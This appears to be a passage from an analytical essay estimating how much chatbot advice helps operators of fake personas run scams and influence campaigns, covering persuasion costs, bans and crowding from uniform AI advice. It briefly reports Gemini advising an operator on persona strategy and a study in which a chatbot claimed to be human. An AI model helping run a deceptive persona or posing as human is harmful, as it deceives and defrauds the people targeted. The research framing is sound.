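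Wrong advice costs an operator with plenty of content $600 a month, compared with $120 for an operator with less, because there is more revenue to lose. If right advice adds $2,250 and wrong advice costs $600, the operator still gains on average from following a chatbot as long as its advice is right more than 21 percent of the time. An operator who abandons a bad idea after one week loses only $150, so the advice then has to be right only about 6 percent of the time. But Emily Hart took three weeks to reach 1,000 followers, so a one-week test might have ended a persona that was about to succeed.

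Advice can also be too optimistic. Herley imagines a scammer who overestimates the share of likely victims tenfold and the payoff fivefold. The scammer also expects to tell likely victims from unlikely ones 99 percent of the time, when the real figure is 90 percent. None of these mistakes seems absurd, but together they make the expected return nearly 7,000 times too high. A chatbot that encouraged a beginner to make all three mistakes could harm the scheme more than one that picked a mediocre audience.

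### The same sum for persuasion

For an influence operation, the formula is shorter:

people persuaded = people reached × average change in support

If 1,000 people each see a message that raises support by 5 percentage points on average, about 50 change sides. Chen and colleagues' 2025 framework adds the cost of getting people's attention. In their experiments, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by about 13 points at first and about 5 points after five weeks. They then priced several ways of reaching people outside a survey.

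| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisements | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with $1 for taking part | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Each figure in the last column is the cost of reaching one person divided by the effect. For the YouTube advertisements, that is $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

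The comparison strongly favors chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would remain outside a survey, and used the lowest answer, 1 percent. The median answer was 14 percent, which would cut the cost of persuading someone by video to about $7. They assumed that the chatbot kept its full effect, which they acknowledge may be too optimistic. The models were from early 2025, though, and newer ones have since beaten campaign advertisements in experiments.

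Even with that generous assumption, the chatbot's large effect almost disappears across the whole audience, because few people who see the advertisement use the chatbot. The Meta advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the chatbot had a 5-point effect on those 73, it persuaded between three and four of them. The average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement is then 0.04 points, slightly less than the 0.05 points assumed for a YouTube video. At these prices, an operator with $300 would persuade four to six people.

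In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had their chatbot claim to be human in some conversations and admit to being an AI in others, and found no difference in how persuasive it was. A human persona might still attract more conversations than an advertised chatbot.

Advice could help or hurt a propagandist with the same follower numbers as in the fraud example. If posts move followers by 0.05 points on average, the operator persuades one person with neither kind of help and five with content only. If advice found an undecided audience that was twice as easy to move, the operator would persuade three people with advice only and 15 with both. But advice to address loyal supporters, most of whom already agree, might reduce the effect to 0.01 points. The operator with both kinds of help would then persuade one or two of 15,000 followers, fewer than with content alone.

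### Bans

Total profit also depends on how many months the account survives. Suppose a generic persona has a 10 percent chance of a ban each month and a popular political one has a 50 percent chance, so they last ten months and two months on average. In the main example, the operator with only content would then make $7,100 before the ban, and the operator with both content and advice would make $5,920, even though the advice quadrupled monthly revenue.

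This changes if the operator can start again after a ban. If each new persona takes a month to build, during which the operator earns nothing and spends $40, the average profit is about $640 a month with content only and $1,960 with both content and advice. Bans therefore reduce the value of advice most when platforms can keep the same person from returning. A banned operator also loses followers but still knows which audience to choose, so a chatbot's advice is worth less the second time.

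### When everyone gets the same advice

Suppose conservative men spend $30,000 a month on personas like Emily. Ten operators would take in $3,000 each. If a chatbot sent 40 operators to this audience, each would take in $750, the same as with a generic persona. With 100, each would take in $300, and the advice would have made them worse off. If operators left whenever they could earn more elsewhere, the number would settle at around 40, and none of them would gain from the advice. The men would still spend $30,000, so crowding hurts the operators much more than it protects the men.

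Crowding could be even worse for slow scams. In one of Herley's examples, a tenfold fall in the share of likely victims cuts the number a scammer can profitably defraud by a factor of 24, because they are harder to find among everyone else.

There are already some signs of crowding. Joan Donovan, who researches media manipulation, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI had helped accounts like these multiply because they are easy to make and offer a clear way to earn money. WIRED's Ej Dickson told KQED that Sam probably did well partly because he had less competition at the time. Kim and Kang found that launches on Product Hunt, a website for new products, rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, especially launches by people working alone, though teams still took most of the top places.

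Chatbots seem to repeat themselves a great deal, which makes crowding more of a problem than it would be if each operator got different advice. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each. They sorted the ideas by purpose, customer need and type of product. The people came up with 208 different combinations and the sessions with 89. The pattern also held for newer models.

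Advice on strategy may be more uniform still. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, had seven leading models choose between opposing business strategies. Almost all of them preferred standing out from competitors to selling a standard product cheaply. Rewording the question changed ChatGPT's preference by less than 2 percent. Across all the strategies, details about the company shifted ChatGPT's answers by only 11 percent on average. Gemini gave Sam this kind of advice when it warned against a generic woman. Telling everyone to be different does no harm in itself, but it does if the chatbot also names the same niche each time. Nobody seems to have tested whether chatbots do this for personas.

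Consulting a different company's chatbot may not help either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared 25 models on open-ended questions and found that they often gave the same core ideas, sometimes in the same words. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that this overstates the similarity, because any two answers to the same question look alike when compared with answers to unrelated questions. It found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs expressing different ideas still met the earlier study's threshold for similarity.

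Different plans can also be described in similar words. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that entries in programming contests had become more alike in their literal code but not in their approach to the problem. Cheng and Gao found in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* that the share of distinctive launches on Product Hunt fell from 25 to 16 percent after ChatGPT's release, but some of that fall may come from chatbots writing similar descriptions of different products.

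Operators can get more varied advice by telling the chatbot more. When Deng and colleagues gave each session a random identity, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the sessions matched the people's 208 combinations. But a beginner who only asks which audience pays best gives the chatbot no such detail. Asking it for something others won't choose may not work well either. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports an experiment with games that rewarded players for choosing differently from each other. People varied their choices more, but language models stayed about as similar as before.

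Falling income would probably spread operators out more effectively than asking better questions. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a freight market in which AI agents nearly all made the same choice at first. How long they kept making it depended on how the market's prices, capacities and ratings responded. Operators of fake personas can see their own income fall but not how many others received the same advice, so a beginner may join a niche just as others are giving up on it.
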